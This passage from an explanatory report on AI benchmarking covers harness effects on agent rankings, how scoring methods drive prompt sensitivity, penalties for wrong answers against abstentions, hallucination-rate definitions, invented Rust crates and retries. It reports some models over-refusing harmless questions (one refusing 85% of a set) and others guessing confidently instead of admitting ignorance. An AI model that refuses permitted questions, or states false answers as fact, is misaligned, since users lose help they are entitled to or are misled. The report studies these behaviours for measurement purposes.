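On OfficeQA, for example, the agent started at 0.341. Claude Opus 5 achieved a gain of 0.67 with mini-swe-agent, raising the agent's score to about 0.78.

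The models doing the editing also needed a harness to work in. Each ran separately in opencode, mini-swe-agent and its own vendor's harness, which was Codex for OpenAI's models, Claude Code for Anthropic's and Kimi CLI for Kimi K3. Each combination of model and harness ran three times on each task. The table gives each model's average rank over the four tasks, where 1 is best. Ursekar and colleagues published the ranks for the shared harnesses, and the ranks in the last column are derived from the gains they published.

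| Model | opencode | mini-swe-agent | Vendor's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.25 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.00 | 4.75 | 5.00 |

Claude Sonnet 5 came second with opencode and fourth with mini-swe-agent. Kendall's tau between the rankings from the two shared harnesses is 0.5, but the harness probably matters less than this suggests. When the researchers combined both harnesses and resampled the runs, they could separate seven of the ten pairs of models. They could not separate Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from one another, so the changes in order among these three may be partly due to chance. Claude Opus 5 came first and GPT-5.6 Terra last in all three columns.

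In this study, using a vendor's own harness gave its models no consistent advantage. Across 20 combinations of model and task, the vendor's harness beat opencode ten times and lost ten times. Against mini-swe-agent, it won six, lost 13 and tied one. Differences on single tasks could still be large. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.11 with Codex and 0.38 with mini-swe-agent, but on GAIA it did better with Codex, by 0.45 to 0.37.

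The same study also compared five successive releases each of Claude Opus and OpenAI's leading GPT models, from November 2025 to July 2026. Newer releases generally did better on GAIA with both the vendor's harness and opencode, so the progress over eight months was large enough to detect with either one. Closely matched models are harder to rank, as Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 also showed.

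Ursekar and colleagues conclude that model comparisons should use shared harnesses. That is sensible for ranking models, though their own results suggest using at least two harnesses. The task they tested, improving another agent's code, is also unusual, and vendor-made harnesses may help more with the everyday programming they were built for.

A company that plans to give its programmers Claude Code or Codex should test those products, because it is buying the harness as well as the model. But it should not attribute the whole difference in results to the models. For example, the fallback to Opus is on by default when Claude Fable 5.2 runs in Claude Code, while a shared harness that uses the API has no fallback unless the evaluator adds one.

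## Whether prompt sensitivity comes from the models or from the scoring

A template can lower a model's score by making the model give more wrong answers, or by changing only the wording of right answers so that a rigid scorer misses them. If most prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring, evaluators need a better scorer more than they need many templates.

Suppose a question asks for the largest planet, with Jupiter as option B and Saturn as option D. The scorer looks for "Answer:" followed by a letter. With one template, the model replies "Answer: B" and gets credit. A second template might produce either of the following outputs:

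| Output with the second template | Scorer's verdict | A reader's verdict | What the template changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The largest planet is Jupiter." | Wrong | Right | Only the wording |
| "Answer: D" | Wrong | Wrong | The answer itself |

The score falls by the same amount in both cases, so the fall alone doesn't reveal the cause. In general:

recorded score = right answers − right answers missed + wrong answers credited

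A template can change all three terms, but only the first measures what the model got right.

### Three ways to score an answer

Log-likelihood scoring, which the original MMLU code used, takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without having the model write anything. Suppose the probabilities for the model's next word are 6% for "B", 3% for "D", 1% each for "A" and "C", and most of the rest for "The", because the model would normally begin with a sentence. The scorer still picks B. If an option is several tokens long, the scorer adds up the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities, which puts long options at a disadvantage unless the scorer corrects for length.

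This method takes little compute and always finds an answer, but it works only if the model is ready to state its choice at the position where the scorer reads the probabilities. Verma (2026) gives an example of it failing in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book on running and testing open-weight models. Qwen3-14B scored between 75.2% and 77.2% on 1,000 MMLU questions when it wrote its answers, and 75.8% with log-likelihood scoring and a plain prompt. When Verma put the questions in the model's chat layout and read the probabilities at the first position of the reply, the score was 21.1%, which is below chance.

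The same mismatch lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral 7B's by only 1.6. An evaluator who scored all three models this way would have recorded a large model-by-prompt interaction that came from the scorer.

Pattern matching looks for an answer in the text a model has written. Verma had Qwen3-8B answer 1,319 GSM8K mathematics problems once, saved the outputs and scored them with three rules.

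| Rule for finding the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Last number in the reply | 90.4% |
| Number after a set marker | 87.9% |
| Phrases such as "answer is", or a final equals sign | 54.6% |

The outputs were identical, so the scoring caused the whole 35.8-point gap. The third rule was the loosest but gave the lowest score, because it often extracted a number from the middle of a calculation.

The third method gives the question, the correct answer and the model's reply to a judge model, which checks whether the reply matches the answer. A judge can match "The largest planet is Jupiter" to option B, but it can also make mistakes.

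### Replacing the scorer with a judge

In *Flaw or Artifact?* (September 2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that scoring causes much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies blamed on models. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. Four were small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B). The others were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash also served as the judge.

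The 12 templates for multiple-choice questions differed in their instructions, option labels (letters or numbers) and requested reply format. With log-likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points with this method and half a point with the judge.

The table gives the average Spearman's rho between the model rankings from different templates.

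| Benchmark | Log-likelihood, four open-weight models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

To check the judge, three students graded 3,600 answers, covering 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. Between the students' majority verdict and the judge's, kappa was 0.92 overall and about 0.98 or higher on the three multiple-choice benchmarks, but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where models answer questions about stories in their own words.

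This is strong evidence that log-likelihood scoring caused the largest swings. It is weaker evidence that evaluators need a judge, because the switch on the multiple-choice benchmarks introduced written answers and a judge at the same time. Extracting the written answers with a simple pattern might have worked nearly as well, as it did for Verma's Qwen3-14B. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used a pattern together with software that recognises equivalent expressions, and the rankings were as stable as they were with the judge (0.96 for both).

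### What the judge did not remove

On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest of the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the four open-weight models reached a correlation of only 0.50 even with the judge. The correlation for all seven models was 0.90, but most of the improvement comes from adding three stronger models. Spearman's rho is 1 − S/10 for four models and 1 − S/56 for seven, where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. A rho of 0.50 among four models means S is 5, and if the three closed models always took the top three places, the same S would give 1 − 5/56 = 0.91 for all seven. Even if every template put the other four in a random order, the seven-model correlation would average 0.82.

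The students' verdicts also show that templates changed the models' answers. Gemma 2 received the same verdict with all 12 templates on 52% of the 50 GPQA-Diamond questions checked. On the other 24, it was right with some templates and wrong with others. A rigid scorer cannot explain this, because people did the scoring. Small models probably guess at many of these questions, so a different template can easily change their answers.

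Agreement among all 12 templates is a strict test, though. Hua and colleagues' agreement statistics imply that, on average, two templates gave different verdicts on at most about 16% of the questions. Many of these differences also cancel out in a model's total score. GPT-4.1 mini kept the same verdict across all templates on only 68% of the MATH questions checked, yet the ranking of the seven models on MATH barely changed.

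In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. No template was consistently best or worst across questions. The pairing of template and question accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual questions. A benchmark average can therefore stay the same while many of the answers behind it change. This is harmless for a ranking based on thousands of questions but matters to someone asking a single question.

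Prompt sensitivity therefore comes partly from the models and partly from the scoring. Poor scoring can make a model's results differ by tens of points between templates. Better scoring reduces these differences, but the template still affects the model's answers, which can change the order of models with similar scores.

### Whether the judge only moves the problem

The tau of 0.18 in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) doesn't refute Hua and colleagues, because the two studies changed different prompts. Hua and colleagues reworded the prompt for the models being tested and kept the judge's instructions fixed. In the newer study, Subasic, Levert and colleagues reworded the judge's instructions in five ways and used the same judge model throughout. The judge graded GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Kimi K2.5 and a Qwen model on 100 examples per task.

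On SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, GPT-4o ranked from first to third and the Qwen model from first to fourth, depending on the prompt's wording. A tau of 0.18 means that two wordings put a pair of models in the same order only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But on one set of everyday conversations, all five wordings produced the same ranking.

Subasic and colleagues measured how well a judge's scores agreed across the five wordings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.47 for correctness and 0.28 for the general quality of a reply, so steadier grading of conversations does not explain the difference between these tasks. The models' scores may have been closer together on SQuAD v2, so that smaller shifts changed their ranking.

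The two studies also gave their judges different tasks. Hua and colleagues' judge decided whether an answer matched the correct one, while Subasic and colleagues' judge rated correctness from 1 to 5, which requires deciding how serious an omission is. The five wordings did not all define the scale the same way. One listed contradictions under both 2 and 1, while three others mentioned them only under 1. SQuAD v2 also includes questions that its passages cannot answer, and none of the wordings explained how to grade a model that declines to answer. Some of the instability may therefore come from unclear grading rules, although people who graded with reworded instructions still agreed much better, at 0.80.

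The choice of judge model also matters. On correctness, gpt-oss-120B's scores had an agreement of 0.85 across the five wordings, close to the average of 0.89 when judges were given the same prompt repeatedly. Qwen3-VL's agreement across the wordings was only 0.20. In Messing's analysis of safety grading, the choice among three judge models and its interactions with the other factors accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the judge's prompt on its own accounted for less than 0.5%.

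Simple matching seems less exposed to this problem. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, no model's average changed by more than 0.8 points. But they did not reword the judge's prompt, so they cannot rule out an effect from its wording.

A judge therefore removes much of the sensitivity when it only has to match a short answer to a known one. When it has to rate quality, its ratings can depend on how its own instructions are worded, and testing more templates on the models will not reveal this. A judge may also favour its own vendor's models, which a fixed grading prompt does not prevent.

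### Evidence on reasoning models

Reasoning models might be less sensitive to templates because they work through a problem whatever the prompt. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, using three prompts. The first was a simple request for the answer, the second gave the model the role of an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and the third allowed only a letter as the response.

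| Model | Plain question | Expert role and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |

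No model's score changed by more than 1.5 points between prompts. The letter-only prompt would have stopped an older model from working through the question, but these models did so before they wrote the letter. Kendall's tau between the rankings from two prompts averaged 0.90, and the only models to change places were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which were within a point of one another.

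The top five models scored so close to 100% that a template had little room to change their scores. The two small models' scores had plenty of room to change but also changed little, though Ku could not establish statistically that their scores with different prompts were within two points of each other. A small test can easily make a model look sensitive to prompts. On a separate test of 77 questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.2% with the plain question and 70.1% with the letter-only prompt, but this difference disappeared on the larger set.

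Ku's study does not prove that reasoning caused the stability, because it did not compare the three prompts with reasoning switched off. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and several other models answered questions about cause and effect more consistently when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly varied across the eight conditions.

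Other results are less reassuring. GPT-5 lost several points when Romanou and colleagues paraphrased questions, though they ran it with minimal reasoning. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 did about equally well on clean text with and without its Thinking mode, but keyboard typos lowered its score in Thinking mode by 14.7 points on average, the largest drop among the leading models tested. However, each task had only 100 questions, and a typo can hide information that the model needs, whereas changing the template normally does not.

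Models can also react differently to the same required format. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 89.3% of hard mathematics problems and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 88.7%, but their scores diverged sharply when they had to answer in set formats. This suggests that a format can affect how well a model solves problems as well as how its answers are scored, though parsing errors could produce a similar gap.

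Scoring by numerical error leaves less room for disputes over wording. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) scored models this way on calculations for electricity networks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 5% of the correct values in 37% to 38% of cases with each of four prompt formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best format changed between a test of 50 cases and one of 100, but the model remained well ahead of Claude in both.

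Reasoning models thus appear less sensitive to ordinary rewording, at least on multiple-choice questions, but they are not less sensitive to every kind of prompt change. All of these models are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so the results are only indirect evidence about today's leading models.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

Each of these studies varied only some of the relevant factors. Hua and colleagues varied both templates and scorers, but none of their seven models reasons at length before answering. They also added two older models, and scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation for Llama 2 7B from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the benefit of better scoring is not confined to recent models. Ku tested reasoning models with several templates but did not compare scorers.

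A crossed experiment would run every template on several generations of models from the same vendors, with reasoning on and off where possible, and score every output with every scoring method. Some templates would change only the wording, and others the answer format. Messing treats changes to the answer format as a separate factor because they can alter how the scorer reads a reply. Repeated runs would show how much scores vary when nothing changes.

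With 12 templates, 500 questions, eight models and three runs, the researchers would collect 144,000 outputs. They could score all of them by pattern matching and with judge models from two vendors, each using several grading prompts, and have people check a sample. Log-likelihood scoring would need separate runs on the open-weight models.

The test is to compare *s*, the standard deviation of the model-by-prompt interaction, under pattern matching and human scoring. If *s* is three points with pattern matching but half a point with human scoring, the scoring causes most of the sensitivity. If it stays near three points with human scoring, the templates are changing the answers. If it stays that high only for older models, newer ones have become less sensitive to the template.

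An evaluator can do part of this without new model runs by scoring saved outputs with two scorers and reading the outputs on which they disagree. If the ranking depends on the scorer, the evaluator should correct the scorer before testing more templates.

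## How to score wrong answers, refusals and invented content

Even when a scorer recognises every right answer, the evaluator must decide how to score the other outputs. These may be false answers, replies of "I don't know", or unusable text, such as a reply that breaks off halfway. Evaluators can count only the correct answers, deduct points for false ones, or discard invalid outputs and prompt the model again. Each policy suits some purpose, but each can also place one vendor's models above equally knowledgeable models from other vendors.

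Suppose two models can each correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions without guessing, and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The cautious model answers "I don't know" to all 400 of those. The other model guesses, getting 100 right and 300 wrong.

### Counting only correct answers

The guesser scores higher on accuracy, 70% to 60%. Ranking by accuracy does no harm if a false answer is no worse for the user than a missing one, as when automatic tests check a program before anyone uses it. It also prevents the evaluator from choosing a penalty for wrong answers that suits a favoured model.

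*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on up to 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. It used the scores to estimate how many parameters closed models have, since larger models store more facts. With no penalty for false answers, the estimates were about 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1 and about 0.5 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7. Deducting one point per false answer made both estimates 1.2 trillion, and deducting two made Claude's the larger. The calibration fitted the open-weight models about equally well in each case, so Li chose accuracy without a penalty because nobody could adjust it towards a preferred result. But a rule that nobody can adjust may still favour some models, and this one favours GPT-4.1, which almost never declined to answer.

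Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that right-or-wrong grading is one reason models hallucinate. A model first learns to predict text, and it will produce some false statements where it cannot tell them from true ones. Later training could teach it to admit uncertainty, but training and evaluation mostly reward correct answers and give an abstention zero, the same as a false answer, so a model scores higher by guessing. A blind guess on a four-option question scores 0.25 points on average. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that MMLU, GSM8K and two other prominent benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

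The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't prove that benchmarks keep models guessing. Ravikumar takes seriously the objection that vendors have already improved abstention through training, without any change to the main benchmarks. Li's results support the objection. When they didn't answer an obscure question correctly, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini gave a false answer 98% to 99% of the time, while the small GPT-5 models did so 3% to 4% of the time. OpenAI released both generations before Kalai and colleagues published their paper. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, also says that models can avoid hallucinations by abstaining.

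Kalai and colleagues repeated their case against accuracy-based evaluation in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). Ranking models by accuracy favours vendors whose models guess more, whatever the cause of the guessing.

### Deducting points for false answers

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a false answer costs a penalty. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, then:

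expected score from answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × penalty

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than penalty / (1 + penalty). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the evaluator therefore sets:

penalty = *t* / (1 − *t*)

Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state a confidence target, so that a model can answer or abstain accordingly. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9.

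Penalties make most sense when people will act on answers without checking them. A buyer can work out the penalty by comparing the harm of a false answer with the benefit of a correct one. If a correct answer saves a support agent five minutes and a false one wastes 15, the penalty is 3, and the agent should want an answer only when the model is at least 75% sure.

The penalty at which two models swap places follows from their scores:

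score = correct − penalty × incorrect

Models A and B tie when correct(A) − penalty × incorrect(A) equals correct(B) − penalty × incorrect(B), which gives:

penalty at the swap = (correct(A) − correct(B)) / (incorrect(A) − incorrect(B))

For the guesser and the cautious model, this is (700 − 600) / (300 − 0) = 1/3. A penalty of 1/3 corresponds to a confidence of 25%, which is the guesser's chance of being right when it guesses.

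SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, provides a real example. GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and abstained on most of the rest. The swap comes at:

(38.2 − 28.9) / (60.8 − 36.1) = 9.3 / 24.7 = 0.38

Both models score 15.3 at that penalty. GPT-4o leads at lower penalties and Claude leads at higher ones. The penalty corresponds to answering only when confidence is above 27%, so Claude is the better choice for anyone who wants an answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. If the two models' results are treated as independent, sampling error means the lead could change at a penalty anywhere between about 0.27 and 0.48.

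Ravikumar rescored these and other models from 2024 with penalties of 1 and 2.

| Model | Abstained | Correct | Incorrect | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.0% | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 39.6% | 23.5% | 36.9% | −13.4 | −50.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| o1-preview | 9.2% | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
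| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.9% | 8.6% | 90.5% | −81.9 | −172.4 |

GPT-4o scores below o1-preview at any penalty, because o1-preview gave more correct answers and fewer false ones. But Claude 3 Sonnet comes first with a penalty of 2, despite getting only 5.7% of the questions right. A model that never answered would score zero and beat all six at either penalty.

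That verdict is right for someone whom a false answer harms twice as much as a correct one helps, because none of these models was worth consulting on such questions. But it is weak evidence of which model knows more. A heavy penalty on a hard benchmark therefore favours the vendor whose models decline most often, while scoring by accuracy favours vendors whose models guess.

Penalties also magnify mistakes in the answer key. If the key marks a correct answer as false, a penalty of 1 makes the model's score two points too low, instead of the one point it would be without a penalty. Such mistakes are common in some sources. When Li checked obscure facts from Wikidata, a public database, against the web, only 25% of the company headquarters passed. The rest often failed because the company had moved.

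Ravikumar recommends publishing scores over a range of penalties. This takes almost no extra work, since anyone can calculate them from the numbers of correct answers, false answers and abstentions. However, the models were not told the penalty when they answered. GPT-4o might have abstained more often if it had been told that a false answer would lose nine points, so the table shows only how its existing behaviour would have scored.

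### Three measures in AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis built a benchmark around this trade-off. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. A grading model then labels each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the benchmark reports three figures:

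accuracy = correct / all questions

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The net score is the penalty rule with a penalty of 1. The hallucination rate has a different denominator from the other two because it leaves out the questions that the model got right. Two models can therefore give the same number of false answers but have different hallucination rates. Suppose each gives 100 false answers to 1,000 questions. If one gets 800 right, its rate is 100 / 200 = 50%. If the other gets 200 right, its rate is 100 / 800 = 12.5%.

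Other benchmarks use other denominators. In *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), models write about 200 words on a randomly chosen person, place or thing, and software first checks whether the text matches the subject at all. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both passed this check 38.8% of the time, but Llama abstained on 31.2% of the questions and Gemma on 2.5%. The table shows their hallucination rates calculated in three ways.

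| Mismatched responses as a share of | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Responses other than abstentions (KGHaluBench's choice) | 43.6% | 60.2% |
| Responses that failed to match, including abstentions (as in AA-Omniscience) | 49.0% | 95.9% |

Llama looks better in every row, but its advantage ranges from 17 to 47 points. A published hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret unless its denominator is also given.

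When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and Claude Opus 4.1 led with 4.8. GPT-5 was more accurate, at 39% against Claude's 36%, but gave a false answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right. On those figures, deducting about 0.16 points for each false answer would be enough to put Claude ahead.

Scores have since risen a great deal, even though the current version omits questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort leads in December with a net score of 67 and also has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%.

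Fable, the most accurate model, gave false answers to about 12% of all questions (its accuracy minus its net score). That is about 57% of the 21% it did not get right, though rounding means the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. When the two Gemini models did not give the right answer, they almost always declined to answer.

Which of them a buyer should prefer depends on how much harm a false answer does. If Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy were 60%, for example, it would be wrong on 1.6% of all questions and would score higher than Fable once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded (79 − 60) / (12 − 1.6) = 1.8 times the credit for a correct one. A buyer who needs at least 65% confidence in each answer would then do better with Gemini.

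LFM3-1.7B's third place shows why a low hallucination rate is not enough to judge a model by. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises with model size, and LFM3-1.7B, judging by its name, has only 1.7 billion parameters. It probably answers few questions correctly and declines most of them.

### The instruction to abstain

In AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues give every model the same system prompt. They instruct it to give only the answer, or to make clear that it doesn't know or needs more information, because admitting this is better than being wrong. The prompt doesn't specify how sure the model should be before answering. The net score rewards answering when confidence is above 50%, but some models might answer only when nearly certain and others whenever they have a plausible answer.

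Suppose again that two models can reliably answer the same 600 of 1,000 questions and have a one-in-four chance of getting each of the other 400 right. With the instruction, one abstains on 300 of those 400 and the other on 100. Their hallucination rates are 20% and 69%, although their underlying accuracy is the same. If a firmer instruction made both abstain on 300, the difference would disappear. This is a model-by-prompt interaction, so a fair test should sample several wordings of the instruction along with the rest of the template.

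The published results from AA-Omniscience, KGHaluBench and Li's probes don't include tests with varied wording, so they cannot show how large this effect is. *Reproducing the experiments for the paper* describes the code for Kalai and colleagues' article in *Nature*, which runs four leading models on all of SimpleQA under different abstention instructions. A comparison could use the same design.

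Models differ in how often they abstain when the prompt doesn't offer that option. Robertson and colleagues ask for an overview of the subject with three specific facts, and their template doesn't mention abstaining. They give one point per correct fact, up to three, and one point for an abstention. The last column of the table, calculated from their published rates, leaves out the point for abstaining.

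| Model | Abstained | Published score | Requested facts it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 65.6% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 63.6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 61.3% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.9% | 52.7% | 40% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7% | 49.6% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5.7% | 47.0% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 46.2% | 30% |

Giving credit for abstaining changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini finish ahead of DeepSeek V3, even though DeepSeek supplied more correct facts. The rule is fairly mild, since giving an abstention a third of full marks has the same effect on the decision to answer as a penalty of 0.5 for a false answer. It still raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by about 16 points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's by less than one.

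Li describes the balance between false answers and refusals as a vendor's signature. On the three most obscure question sets, when Claude models did not get a question right, they gave a false answer 11% of the time on average. Google's smaller Gemma models did so 89% to 97% of the time. But the rate was as low as 10% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 35% for Gemini 3 Flash, and OpenAI's rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5% between two generations of small models. An evaluator therefore cannot predict a new model's behaviour from its vendor's name. Google's models now have the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience.

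A model's tendency to abstain seems to carry over between tests. GPT-4.1 hardly ever abstained in either Li's study or KGHaluBench, and GPT-5 mini abstained often in both, although the templates were quite different. Li used a system prompt to request direct, concise answers and, in the questions about researchers, also told the model to say so if it didn't know the person. The similar results under different templates suggest that the instruction is not the main cause of the largest differences between models, though it could easily matter between models with similar abstention rates.

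Refusals can also hide what a model knows. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% on Li's questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. On one of the harder sets, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet refused only 15%. The newer model may know just as much, but we can't tell from a count of correct answers.

Ravikumar argues for scoring safety refusals separately, because a model that declines a dangerous request is not admitting ignorance. AA-Omniscience's grading instructions count both refusals and admissions of ignorance as "not attempted", so a filter that blocks a harmless biology question would lower a model's hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis labels Fable's results "Default Fallback", which suggests that a substitute Claude model answered any blocked questions.

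Some benchmarks require the model to abstain in a set format. Ravikumar warns that this would favour closed models, whose vendors can retrain them to use the format, unless the evaluator supplies a prompt that gets open-weight models to use it too.

### Invented packages

Short factual questions have an answer key, but when a model writes a program or a report, the evaluator has to decide what counts as one claim and what to check it against. Software packages seem easiest to check, since public registries list the ones that exist.

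Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, studied crates, the packages used in the programming language Rust. If a language model invents a crate, the program can break. There is also a security risk if an attacker registers a harmful crate under the invented name, though a Rust programmer must list a crate in a separate file before the computer downloads it.

The researchers first built a list of valid names from the official registry, Rust's built-in crates, its compiler's crates and alternative names used in public projects. Their checker then searched each program for three patterns that can refer to a crate, such as a word followed by two colons. It flagged every name that was not on the list:

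hallucination rate = flagged names / all names found

Six models each attempted 2,794 programming tasks. The checker found 48,494 names and flagged 10,779 of them, or 22.2%. Rates ranged from 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.9% for Claude Opus 4.

These rates are probably too high, because the checker can mistake other parts of the language for crates. Rust's standard library, `std`, contains a module called `thread`. Rust accepts both the full path, `std::thread::spawn`, and the shorter `thread::spawn` after the line `use std::thread;`. Under the published rules, the checker would find only `std` in the first version and flag nothing. In the second, it would find `std` and `thread` and flag `thread` as an invented crate, giving a hallucination rate of 50%.

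"Thread" was the most frequently flagged name, with 1,086 cases. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that almost half of the flagged names are real modules, but they treat them as mistakes by the models, which had supposedly confused modules with crates. Some probably were mistakes, but the checker's rules cannot distinguish them from correct shortened references.

Other flagged names look like errors in reading the programs. Half of the ten most common are ordinary Rust types with an extra "t" in front, such as "trefcell" for `RefCell` and "ttcplistener" for `TcpListener`. The checker probably kept the "t" from `\t`, which programs often use to write a tab character. The researchers acknowledge that wrongly parsed names, missing aliases and private packages can cause false alarms.

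They point out that they applied the same rule consistently to every model. But a model that tends to write short references will still look worse than one that writes full paths, so the ten-point gap between Claude and Gemini may reflect coding style as well as invented packages.

Trying to build each program with its list of dependencies would catch most of these false alarms. Zheng and colleagues suggest a checker that distinguishes crates from modules and compares the code with that list. Even a perfect registry check would miss some failures, such as a real package that has nothing to do with the task. It would also accept an invented name once an attacker had registered it.

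### References and unsupported claims

Invented references raise the same problem, because the database an evaluator uses to check a cited paper may lack it or confuse two authors. Li asked 345 questions about computer scientists, in which the model had to name the person's field and one paper, system, institution or colleague. The judge model compared each reply with a short record that included the researcher's five top papers and most frequent co-authors, so it could mistake a real but little-known paper for an invention. An audit also flagged 59 of these questions because another researcher had the same name.

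A checker should separate references it has shown to be false from those it could not find. People can then review the ones it could not find, or at least a sample from each model. They should also check that each real paper supports the claim it is cited for, since a model can cite a real paper and misstate its contents.

For summaries and reports, the source documents take the place of the registry. In its version of Harvey's legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis compares every document a model produces with the task's source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination receives no credit, even if it meets all the other criteria. This is a reasonable standard for legal work, where one invented fact can ruin an otherwise good document.

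Scoring documents by whether they contain any material falsehood favours short answers. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being materially false, a document with 20 claims has an 82% chance of containing no material falsehoods, while one with 100 claims has a 37% chance. Dividing false claims by all claims removes this bias, but it lets a model lower its rate by adding obvious true statements. An evaluator can guard against both problems by reporting the share of documents with a material falsehood, the number of falsehoods per document and how much of the required content each document covers.

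Omitting a fact is a different failure from stating a false one, but Robertson and colleagues count both as incorrect, so their fact-level hallucination rate combines them. A model that leaves out an uncertain birthplace gets the same mark as one that invents a birthplace. The rate also can't settle small differences between models, because their fact checker agreed with human judgement only 88% of the time.

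### Discarding outputs and trying again

The third policy is to discard an invalid output and run the model again, which makes the most sense when the product does the same. If a company's software rejects a badly formatted order and automatically requests another, a benchmark without retries underestimates how well the system will work. Retrying after a server fault also keeps a host's problem from counting against the model.

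Retries can give some models extra chances. Zheng and colleagues tested a method in which the model checked its own crate names and, if it judged one to be invented, rewrote the program up to three times.

| Model | Original prompt | Self-check and up to three retries |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCoder 8B | 19.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 236B | 21.9% | 18.7% |

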